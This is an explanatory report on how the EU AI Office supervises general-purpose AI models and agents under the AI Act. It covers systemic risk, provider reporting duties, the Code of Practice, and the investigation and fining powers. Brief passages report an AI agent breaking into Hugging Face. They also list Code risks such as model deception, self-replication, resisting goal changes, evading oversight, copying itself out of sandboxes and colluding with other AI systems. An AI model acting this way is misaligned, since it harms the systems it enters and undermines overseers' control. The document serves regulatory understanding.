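# The EU AI Office, scientific panel alerts and the supervision of systemic risk from AI agents

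## What is the AI Office, and what does the AI Act mean by systemic risk?

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models. These models can do many kinds of work, and other companies can build them into their own products; examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Office works under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to investigate the companies that make such models, order them to correct problems and fine them. The Act directs it to pay particular attention to "systemic risk", a term that bank supervisors use in a different sense.

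### The law and the office

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a kind of product-safety law, and most of it still works that way. It sorts AI systems by what people use them for. The Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels: nine banned practices, such as social scoring; high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or scores credit; uses with limited risk; and everything else. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, before the law was finished. A model that can write a poem, a contract or a computer program has no single use to sort it by. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) recounts how the negotiators responded with separate rules for general-purpose models, and how systemic risk entered the text at that late stage.

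The European Commission created the AI Office before the AI Act had passed. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) made it part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the department for digital policy, rather than a separate agency, and placed it under that department's annual management plan. Article 3(47) of the Act calls the Office a "function" of the Commission, and every reference to the AI Office in the Act counts in law as a reference to the Commission, so it is the Commission that fines model providers. The Office's tasks under the founding decision include helping to speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI in Europe, so it both promotes and polices the industry. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) put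 its staff at 145 in July 2026, with 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance.

Several other bodies share the work. The AI Board, which the European Commission's *European AI Office* page describes as a key advisory body, is made up of member state representatives and coordinates national authorities. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports enforcement and can send the Office a formal warning called a qualified alert. In each country, market surveillance authorities check whether products comply with EU law and supervise the AI systems outside the Office's remit.

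The Act has taken effect in stages:

- **1 August 2024.** The Act entered into force, though most of its duties came later.
- **2 August 2025.** The rules for general-purpose models began to apply, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* sets out. The Commission could not yet enforce them.
- **27 July 2026.** The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, entered into force. It widened the AI Office's competence over AI systems. It also delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.
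- **2 August 2026.** The Commission gained its powers to investigate and penalise the providers of general-purpose models.

Soares reported that, days before that last date, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers.

### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The Act regulates models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model is trained software that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into many products. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images. An AI system is the working product, which takes in input and produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Besides a model, it needs at least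 an interface through which people can use it. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on GPT models.

The amended definitions on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page distinguish the roles that companies can have under the Act. The *provider* develops a model or a system and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A *downstream provider* builds a system that contains a model, often another company's. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system in its own activities. If a software firm builds a customer-service assistant on an Anthropic model and sells it to an insurer, Anthropic is the provider of the model, the software firm is the downstream provider and the insurer is the deployer. A company can hold several roles at once, as OpenAI does when it offers both a model and the chatbot that runs on it.

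These labels determine who has which duties. Duties concerning systemic risk fall on the provider of the model, while duties concerning a particular use, such as hiring, fall mainly on the provider and deployer of the system. Carey finds a gap between the two. A company whose model poses systemic risk has a long list of obligations. Unless its product counts as high-risk, a company that builds on that model may only have to tell people that they are dealing with AI, even though any harm will usually come through a product.

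### What Article 3(65) requires

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale along the value chain. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) lists the same three criteria as the test for identifying risks under the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for model providers.

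*High-impact capabilities* are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises whenever somebody releases a better model. Carey calls the definition recursive. It also ties systemic risk to what the best models can do and weaker ones cannot. Expert help in making a biological weapon fits easily, but a chatbot that gives out wrong train times does not, even if it affects many passengers, because a far weaker model could make the same mistake.

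The *significant impact on the Union market* can come from the models' reach or from harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, whether that harm has already happened or can reasonably be foreseen. Because foreseeable effects count, the Commission need not wait for harm to occur. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, loss of human control over AI, damage to fundamental rights, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

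Another part of the definition is *propagation at scale across the value chain*. The value chain runs from the model provider through downstream providers to deployers and the people they serve. If a model has a flaw that lets an attacker override its instructions, a thousand products built on it may have the flaw too, which explains why the Act puts these duties on the model provider. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that model providers are best placed to deal with some risks, since otherwise every downstream developer would have to build the same safeguard. But they add that a model provider cannot foresee every risk that appears once the model is connected to particular tools in a particular setting.

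### How a model enters the top tier

Article 51 sets the criteria for models with systemic risk, the Act's top tier. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

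Testing a model's capabilities is slow and the results are open to argument, so the Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. A machine doing a million billion of these operations every second would need more than 300 years to finish. The threshold applies to the total over the whole of training, not to operations per second. A provider whose model exceeds it can still argue that the model's specific characteristics should keep it out of the systemic-risk tier.

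Reaching the threshold cost tens of millions of dollars for models from 2024 and early 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, roughly twice the threshold. Its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic's chief executive said cost "a few $10M's" to train, is 3.6 × 10^25. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, or 46 times the threshold.

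The Act's compute threshold is no longer near the frontier, and the number of models above it is growing. In December 2024, the European Commission's questions and answers in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described such models as the work of a handful of companies. Epoch AI's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, a 2025 Epoch AI report, projected that around 30 models would pass the higher threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the Act's threshold by the end of 2028. That would be a heavy load for a safety team of 38. The Commission can move the threshold by delegated act, a binding measure that changes non-essential parts of a law without a new vote on the whole law.

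Under a recital in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Carey doubts that computation thresholds are. A model below the threshold could be dangerous inside critical infrastructure, while one above it could be harmless. Developers can also use less computation to train a model and more to run it, and the threshold does not count the computation used to run it.

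The Commission can remedy at least the first of these problems by designating a model as posing systemic risk. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria it must consider, including the model's size, training data, autonomy and number of users, with 10,000 registered business users in the EU as one marker of reach. In its guidance on agents, the Commission notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It could therefore designate a smaller model that works well as an agent, though it would still be judging only that one model.

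### Systemic risk in finance

The phrase has a longer history in finance. Carey quotes Kaufman and Scott, who define systemic risk as the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to its individual parts. The sign of this risk is that most or all of the parts move together. Banks hold the same assets, lend to one another and react to the same news, so trouble spreads between them by contagion or hits them all at once.

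An invented example shows how this can happen when every firm looks sound. Ten banks each have €8 million of capital to absorb losses, and each owns €20 million of the same bond. All ten follow a prudent rule of selling if the rating agency downgrades the bond. A supervisor tests each bank separately and finds that its sale alone would push the price down by 5 per cent and cost it €1 million, so all ten pass comfortably. Then the agency downgrades the bond. All ten sell on the same day, the price falls by half, and each bank loses €10 million, which is more than its capital. The supervisor made no error in any of the tests, but each test left out what the other nine banks would do.

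Supervision that looks for this kind of fragility is called *macroprudential*. A macroprudential supervisor examines who holds the same assets, who owes money to whom, and which service everybody depends on. A single bank's accounts don't show any of this, even when they are honest.

Carey regards the AI Act's concept as the wider of the two because it covers harm to democracy, rights and public health as well as failures inside an industry. That is fair about the harms, but the Act covers a narrower range of causes. Its definition starts from the capabilities of advanced models and the damage they lead to, whereas in the example of the banks no single firm has a dangerous property.

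### Agents, and what happens between them

The difference matters more because many models now work as agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as databases, browsers and payment services, with limited human oversight. Article 3 does not define agents, but Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most of them are AI systems under the Act. An agent ecosystem forms when many agents, models and tools from different companies interact and no single operator runs the whole.

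In a hypothetical case, a retailer's buying agent runs on company A's model with systemic risk. A wholesaler uses a selling agent that start-up B built on company C's smaller open-weight model, which anyone can download. Both agents call a stock-and-price tool run by company D. One wrong reading from the tool makes hundreds of such agents in several countries cancel and reorder at once, which delays hospital supplies.

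A and C are providers of models, B is a downstream provider, and the retailer and the wholesaler are deployers. Only A's model is in the top tier. D may have no role under the Act if its tool is an ordinary database with no AI, yet the tool has the same effect here as the rating agency had on the banks. Cancelling an order that looks certain to fail is as reasonable for one buyer as selling a downgraded bond is for one bank. An evaluator could test A's model thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

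Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on three assumptions that are harder to sustain for AI agents: that one can draw a boundary around a model or system when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility can be clearly divided among the companies involved. The AI Office's powers rest on the same assumptions, so it is unclear whether a supervisor designed around single models can oversee interactions among many.

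## What must providers of the most capable models tell the AI Office?

The AI Office learns about a model mostly from the company that makes it. A provider must tell the Office when it has, or will soon have, a model in the top tier. It must then keep records, test the model, reduce its risks and protect it against theft. Articles 52, 53 and 55 of the AI Act set out these duties briefly, and the Code of Practice supplies most of the detail, including which documents a provider writes and when the Office gets them.

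### The duties in the Act

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will reach it. The two weeks can therefore start before the model is finished. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold, according to a recital on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

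A provider can include arguments against top-tier status with its notification. If it fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out about it. Providers can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only for new reasons. The Commission must also publish and update a list of top-tier models.

Article 53 covers all general-purpose models, including those below the top tier. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities if they ask. It must also give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models need not prepare the technical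 documentation or the information for downstream providers, unless the model poses systemic risk. In the purchasing example, if company C releases its smaller model under a free and open-source licence, it owes no documentation to start-up B, which built the selling agent on it.

Article 55 also requires providers of top-tier models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level and their sources, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The remaining duties are to report serious incidents and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is acceptable.

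### The Framework and the Model Report

The Code's Safety and Security chapter, which independent experts drafted over nine months, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk and calls for two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, and a Model Report applies that method to a particular model. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page has the full text.

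In the Framework, a provider defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. A tier might begin where a model can guide a novice through a sophisticated cyberattack. The provider describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It also explains when it will run quick tests during development, who is responsible for managing risk, and whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on the decision to go ahead. At least once a year after launch, the provider must check whether it has followed the Framework and whether the Framework is still adequate.

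In the Model Report, the provider must justify releasing the model by explaining in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable. It must also state its safety margins and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report must include the relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that the Office's staff can compare a score with what the model did. It also covers the safeguards and their limits, any available reports from external evaluators, and the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months.

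The table shows the deadlines for a signatory that learns on 1 March 2027 that its model will pass the threshold, and launches it on 1 September.

| What the AI Office receives | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider knows that it will | 15 March 2027 |
| Framework | Final version within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before launch; access for the Office within five business days after that | 19 April 2027 |
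| Model Report | By the time of launch | 1 September 2027 |
| Updated Model Report | At least every six months for the provider's most capable models, with some exceptions; sooner if the case for release weakens | 1 March 2028 |

These duties do not amount to a licensing system, because the provider decides whether the risks are acceptable and the Office may receive the Model Report only on the day the model is released to the public. The report can arrive up to 15 business days later if the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report with its reasons for release. Signatories publish only summaries for the public, where these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can leave out commercially sensitive material.

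Under the Code's cybersecurity commitment, each signatory must name the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include criminal or other non-state groups, which the Code describes as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, and insiders, a term that covers the company's own models. Providers must also run models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out of the company. The security commitment does not apply to models less capable than one that anyone can already download.

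### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list, nor are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. The number of signatures is a poor measure of the chapter's reach because many signatories are small companies without a top-tier model. The chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. The Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed.

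The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, which the Act reserves for companies that meet European harmonised standards (technical standards written to match the law).

A company that has not signed the Code has the same duties under the Act. Under the amended wording of Article 55, which appears in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. But it has not promised to write a Model Report or meet the Code's deadlines, so the Office may have to formally request information that signatories send routinely.

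### What the Code says about agents

The Safety and Security chapter governs models rather than AI systems, but much of it concerns what models do as agents. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The Code links it to deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals, among other causes.

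To find further risks, providers work through lists of possible sources. Several entries describe agents and the way they interact:

- **Capabilities**, or what a model can do, include operating autonomously, planning far ahead, evading human oversight and using tools, up to operating a computer.
- **Propensities**, or what a model tends to do, include colluding with other AI systems, failing to coordinate with them and coming into conflict with them.
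- **Affordances and context**, or what the model's surroundings make possible, include access to tools and other models, the level of human oversight, and interactions with other AI systems.

The drafters clearly had dangers from interactions between agents in mind, but a provider only has to consider these sources when it looks for risks stemming from its own model. It can conclude that a bad interaction is not a systemic risk, because both the Code and the Act require a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

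The testing rules are firmer. Evaluators must give the model tools and supporting software equivalent to those it will have in expected use, as far as the provider knows about them. If a provider later gives its model new tools that materially weaken the case for release, it must repeat the full risk assessment and update the Model Report before customers get the change. In the purchasing example, company A would have to test its model with ordering tools if it knew that customers planned to use them. Company A might never learn that hundreds of buyers rely on company D's stock-and-price tool, since under the Code a provider has to report only what it already knows about how others build the model into their products.

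Measure 5.1 comes closest to a safeguard for whole agent ecosystems. It requires "appropriate" safety mitigations that hold up against attack. Its examples include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, limiting access to vetted users, and techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as model identifications, specialised communication protocols and incident monitoring tools. The examples are all optional. An identifier would let the wholesaler tell which orders came from agents running on A's model, but A can satisfy the measure without providing one. Even if A did provide one, the wholesaler would learn nothing about agents from companies that used no identifier.

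### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 of the Code deals with the people behind these documents. In October 2026 the Commission published a legal analysis of it, European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and ends in a detailed checklist for providers. The measure divides the work into four responsibilities, and the Code describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

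- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- **Ownership** of the risks belongs to the executives whose work creates them, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** belong to a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance**, meaning a check on whether the whole process works, belongs to somebody such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

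The separation matters because the head of research has reasons to want a launch, so someone of similar rank with no product to ship should be able to object. Providers must describe in the Framework how they allocate responsibilities, which lets the AI Office see whether such a person exists. The commitment also calls for enough staff, money, information and computing power to do these jobs, and for a culture in which employees can challenge decisions. The analysis draws on the wording and purpose of the Code and on practice in other safety-critical industries.

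### Complaints and whistleblowers

The AI Office can also learn of problems that the provider has not reported. Under Article 89(2), a downstream provider can complain that the company behind its model has broken Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) calls for a reasoned complaint with enough information to assess it, and suggests attaching evidence. The Office promises confidentiality, but complainants must identify themselves, which could deter a start-up that depends on the provider it accuses.

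Everyone else has a narrower route. The Latvian central bank, Latvijas Banka, explains that consumers, companies and public interest groups can use the complaint tool. But the tool covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, chiefly those whose provider also made the underlying model and those inside very large online platforms or search engines. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* page expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. In the purchasing example, a hospital whose supplies arrive late therefore could not use either channel to complain that company A had assessed its model badly, even though the hospital may have the best evidence of harm.

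People with a professional connection to a provider can also report violations anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, where they can attach documents and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. The chairs of the group that drafted the Safety and Security chapter asked for such a channel in July 2025, and the Commission opened it that November. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the EU's Whistleblower Directive would protect people who reported breaches of the Act against retaliation only from 2 August 2026, so employees who used the tool before then relied mainly on anonymity.

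### Checking what providers say

Most of what the Office knows still comes from the companies it supervises. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, judges its own model against them and writes the report. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this much discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents. They also consider occasional oversight a poor fit for systems that act continuously. A Model Report every six months is occasional oversight, although the Code also requires monitoring between reports.

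The Code requires signatories to have qualified outsiders test a model before launch, in addition to testing it themselves. For most risks, the Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for an evaluation. After launch, signatories must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

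A provider can skip external testing before launch in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, a comparison the provider makes itself and justifies in the Model Report. The second is when the provider searches early for qualified testers and finds none, as long as it takes the added uncertainty into account.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected during drafting that requiring "non-restrictive" access for evaluators went far beyond existing practice. It favored letting companies choose among several approaches, such as bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws. The final text requires "adequate" access, a term that providers and evaluators could interpret differently.

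An outside evaluator is useful only if it is competent and free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. The Code rules out financial, operational or managerial dependence on the provider, but the provider still chooses the evaluator and supplies the access and computing power. At a July 2026 workshop, the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence. *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the European Commission's October account of the workshop, reports positive feedback and some concerns, and describes the Office's views as open to change. A published score would make it harder for a provider to pick a weak or friendly evaluator. The Office would also need people to read the evaluation results. The chairs wanted 100 staff in its AI safety unit, which had 38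 in July 2026.

The Office is now looking at embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. This would come closer to the continuous oversight that Gardhouse and colleagues find lacking. Evaluators could read incident records and logs directly, and might examine unreleased models that the company uses internally. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, from 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop on the method in January 2027. The call does not settle how much access evaluators should have, whether a regulator should grade them, or on what grounds a provider could redact or delay their findings. It also covers access to only one provider at a time, so an evaluator inside company A could read A's logs but not those of start-up B or company D.

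## What can the AI Office do to investigate and correct a provider?

If a provider's documents leave the AI Office in doubt, the Commission can demand more information, test the model itself, order changes and fine the company. As a last resort, it can take the model off the EU market. Articles 88 to 94 and 101 of the AI Act give it these powers. The Commission added procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

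| Step | When the Commission can take it | What it can demand | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Before any of the next three steps | Nothing; the provider takes part voluntarily | No specific fine |
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to check compliance, or the scientific panel needs it for its work | Documents and answers | Fine |
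| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk at EU level | Access to the model, including source code | Fine |
| Measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate; mitigation measures have a further condition | Compliance, mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Fine |
| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach, once the provider has had a chance to reply | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Member states can enforce payment at the Commission's request |

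*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes requests, evaluations and measures as a sequence of escalating powers. The Commission will probably use them in that order, but the Act does not require it to. The Commission can evaluate a model with systemic risk without first requesting documents, and it can fine a company for breaching the Act's basic duties without first evaluating a model.

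### Who can start an investigation

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office (activeMind.legal, *Article 88*). National market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to act where this is necessary and proportionate for their own tasks.

That could matter to people harmed by a model. The hospital in the purchasing example cannot use the Commission's complaint channels against company A, but Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act, and the authority must take the complaint into account. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests that such a complaint might concern a model as well as a system, in which case the authority could take the matter to the Commission, though it says this reading would have to be confirmed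 in practice.

Article 89 makes the Office responsible for monitoring providers, including whether signatories follow the Code of Practice. In its guidelines, the Commission promises to place more trust in signatories and to focus on how well they follow the Code. Non-signatories can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail, as Christoph notes.

The powers cover any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

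### Dialogue and requests for information

The AI Office's "first tool of choice" is the technical compliance dialogue, in which it discusses with providers how they assess and reduce systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Office held such dialogues before August 2026 and expected to intensify them afterwards.

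The Act also provides for a more formal structured dialogue before a request for information, a request for access or a measure. There is no specific fine for declining, but Article 53(3) places a general duty on providers to cooperate with the Commission. Under the procedural rules, an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five-year period within which the Commission must impose any fine.

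Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline, though the Act does not say how long the deadline should be. A provider can ask for more time before the deadline passes, and the Commission then considers the provider's reasons and whether a delay would harm the investigation. The provider's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

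Elsewhere, EU law distinguishes a *simple request* from a *request by decision*. In competition cases, under Regulation 1/2003, a company can leave a simple request unanswered without penalty, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. The company must answer a request by decision. The Commission can fine it for not answering, and the company can ask the EU courts to annul the decision. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on very large online platforms and search engines, has the same two forms of request.

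Article 91 does not mention simple requests, but Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office titled its first requests, in August 2026, "Simple request for information". Article 91 still obliges a provider to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91.

A provider fined for not answering a request for information would have one reasonable argument, which is that Article 91 only requires the Commission to warn about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, whereas Article 92 requires an explicit warning about fines for refusing access. The Commission could avoid this argument by repeating an unanswered request as a formal decision that warns of a fine for not answering.

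### Testing the model

If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check compliance. For models with systemic risk, it can also investigate the risk, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It must consult the AI Board first, but the current text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page does not require the Board's consent.

Article 92 mentions access through source code and through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send a model questions and receive its answers. The much more specific procedural rules let the Commission ask for the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and for access to the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's internal state while the model is running. The Commission's access can equal or exceed that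 of the provider's own employees.

The type of access determines what an evaluator can find out. Through an API, an evaluator sees only what the model returns, possibly after safety filters have removed the worst answers. With the weights, the evaluator can run the model without those filters, or train it further to see what someone determined to misuse it could make it do.

The Commission requests access by a decision that must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The Commission can set minimum speeds to prevent a provider from offering a connection too slow for thousands of tests. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's activity, because the provider could otherwise see which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for and fix only those. The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, so a provider could reasonably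 object to handing over its model weights for a check on its copyright policy.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. Before appointing an expert, it must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management or staff with a provider, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically rule an expert out. Christoph considers the pool of qualified independent evaluators very small, so a strict ban might leave few candidates.

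Providers can object to an expert in writing, but the Commission can dismiss the expert because of the objection only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. This strict standard makes it harder for a provider to delay an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another.

### Ordering changes or a withdrawal

The European Commission's *Article 93* page currently lists three kinds of measure. The Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It can also request that the provider mitigate a systemic risk, or that it restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with these requests.

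Oddly, the compliance clause in this list does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can order a provider to mitigate a systemic risk only after carrying out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without an evaluation, but a fine does not make the model safer.

The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall has no such condition and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. EU law requires penalties and orders to be proportionate, so a court would presumably want much stronger reasons for a recall than for an order to produce a missing document.

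The provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments. If it proposes mitigation measures during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. For example, the provider of a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws might offer to limit that ability to vetted security firms. The Commission would then get an enforceable safeguard without a long dispute. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the law. If the provider later breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

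In an urgent case, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. The order can keep a model off the market. The Commission might use it against a company about to release a dangerous model without having notified the Commission.

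This power appears in the Commission's procedural rules, not in the AI Act. A provider could therefore argue that the Commission had given itself a new power when the Act only authorised it to set the procedure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 of the Act already lets it restrict a model.

### The provider's defence and the fine

Article 94, in the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* page, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's Market Surveillance Regulation, which covers ordinary products such as toys and machinery. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The authority must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts, but in an emergency it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

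Before it can fine a provider, the Commission must open proceedings, send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The written reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence.

After receiving the findings, the provider can also ask to see the Commission's file. The provider gets the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they cannot show it to the provider. Neither the provider nor these advisers can see internal papers of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel.

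These rules limit the confidentiality that the European Commission promises to a start-up that complains about its model supplier. Anyone who voluntarily submits documents agrees that the Commission may disclose them to the other side under these rules.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider for refusing a request, giving a misleading answer, or breaking "the relevant provisions" of the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, these words probably cover procedural duties too, such as notifying the Commission of a model that has reached the top tier. When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or a code of practice. The European Commission's *Article 101* page has the current text.

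A provider can appeal a fine to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The maximum fine of 3 per cent of turnover is lower than the 6 per cent under the DSA or the 4 per cent under the EU's data protection law, but Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Each investigative step restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

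Article 101 is less clear about periodic penalty payments, which grow for every day that a company disobeys. It mentions them in its rules on setting amounts but, unlike the DSA, it neither gives the Commission the power to impose them nor sets a rate. Without these payments, a company that has paid a fine for refusing access owes nothing more for continuing to refuse, unless the Commission brings a new case.

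### An example: misleading answers, then a refusal

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion offers a model with systemic risk in the EU. The Office wants to know how well the model can break into computer networks. The deadlines below are invented, except for the 21 days for the company's defence.

1. **1 March 2027.** The Commission sends a request for information, with three weeks to reply. The company answers that the model failed all its hacking tests. An employee then sends the Office records showing that it passed a third of them.
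2. **12 April.** After consulting the AI Board, the Commission adopts a decision that requires access to the model's API and weights by 26 April. The company refuses.
3. **3 May.** The Commission opens proceedings over both the misleading answer and the refusal.
4. **1 June.** It sends its preliminary findings. The company has until at least 22 June to reply, and can now see the file.
5. **Autumn.** The Commission decides on a fine, and the company can go to court.

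Three per cent of €20 billion is €600 million, which is the maximum fine because it exceeds €15 million. The €15 million figure only matters for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Article 101 does not settle whether two breaches share one maximum. On the cautious reading they do, but if the Commission could apply the limit to each breach separately, the total could reach €1.2 billion.

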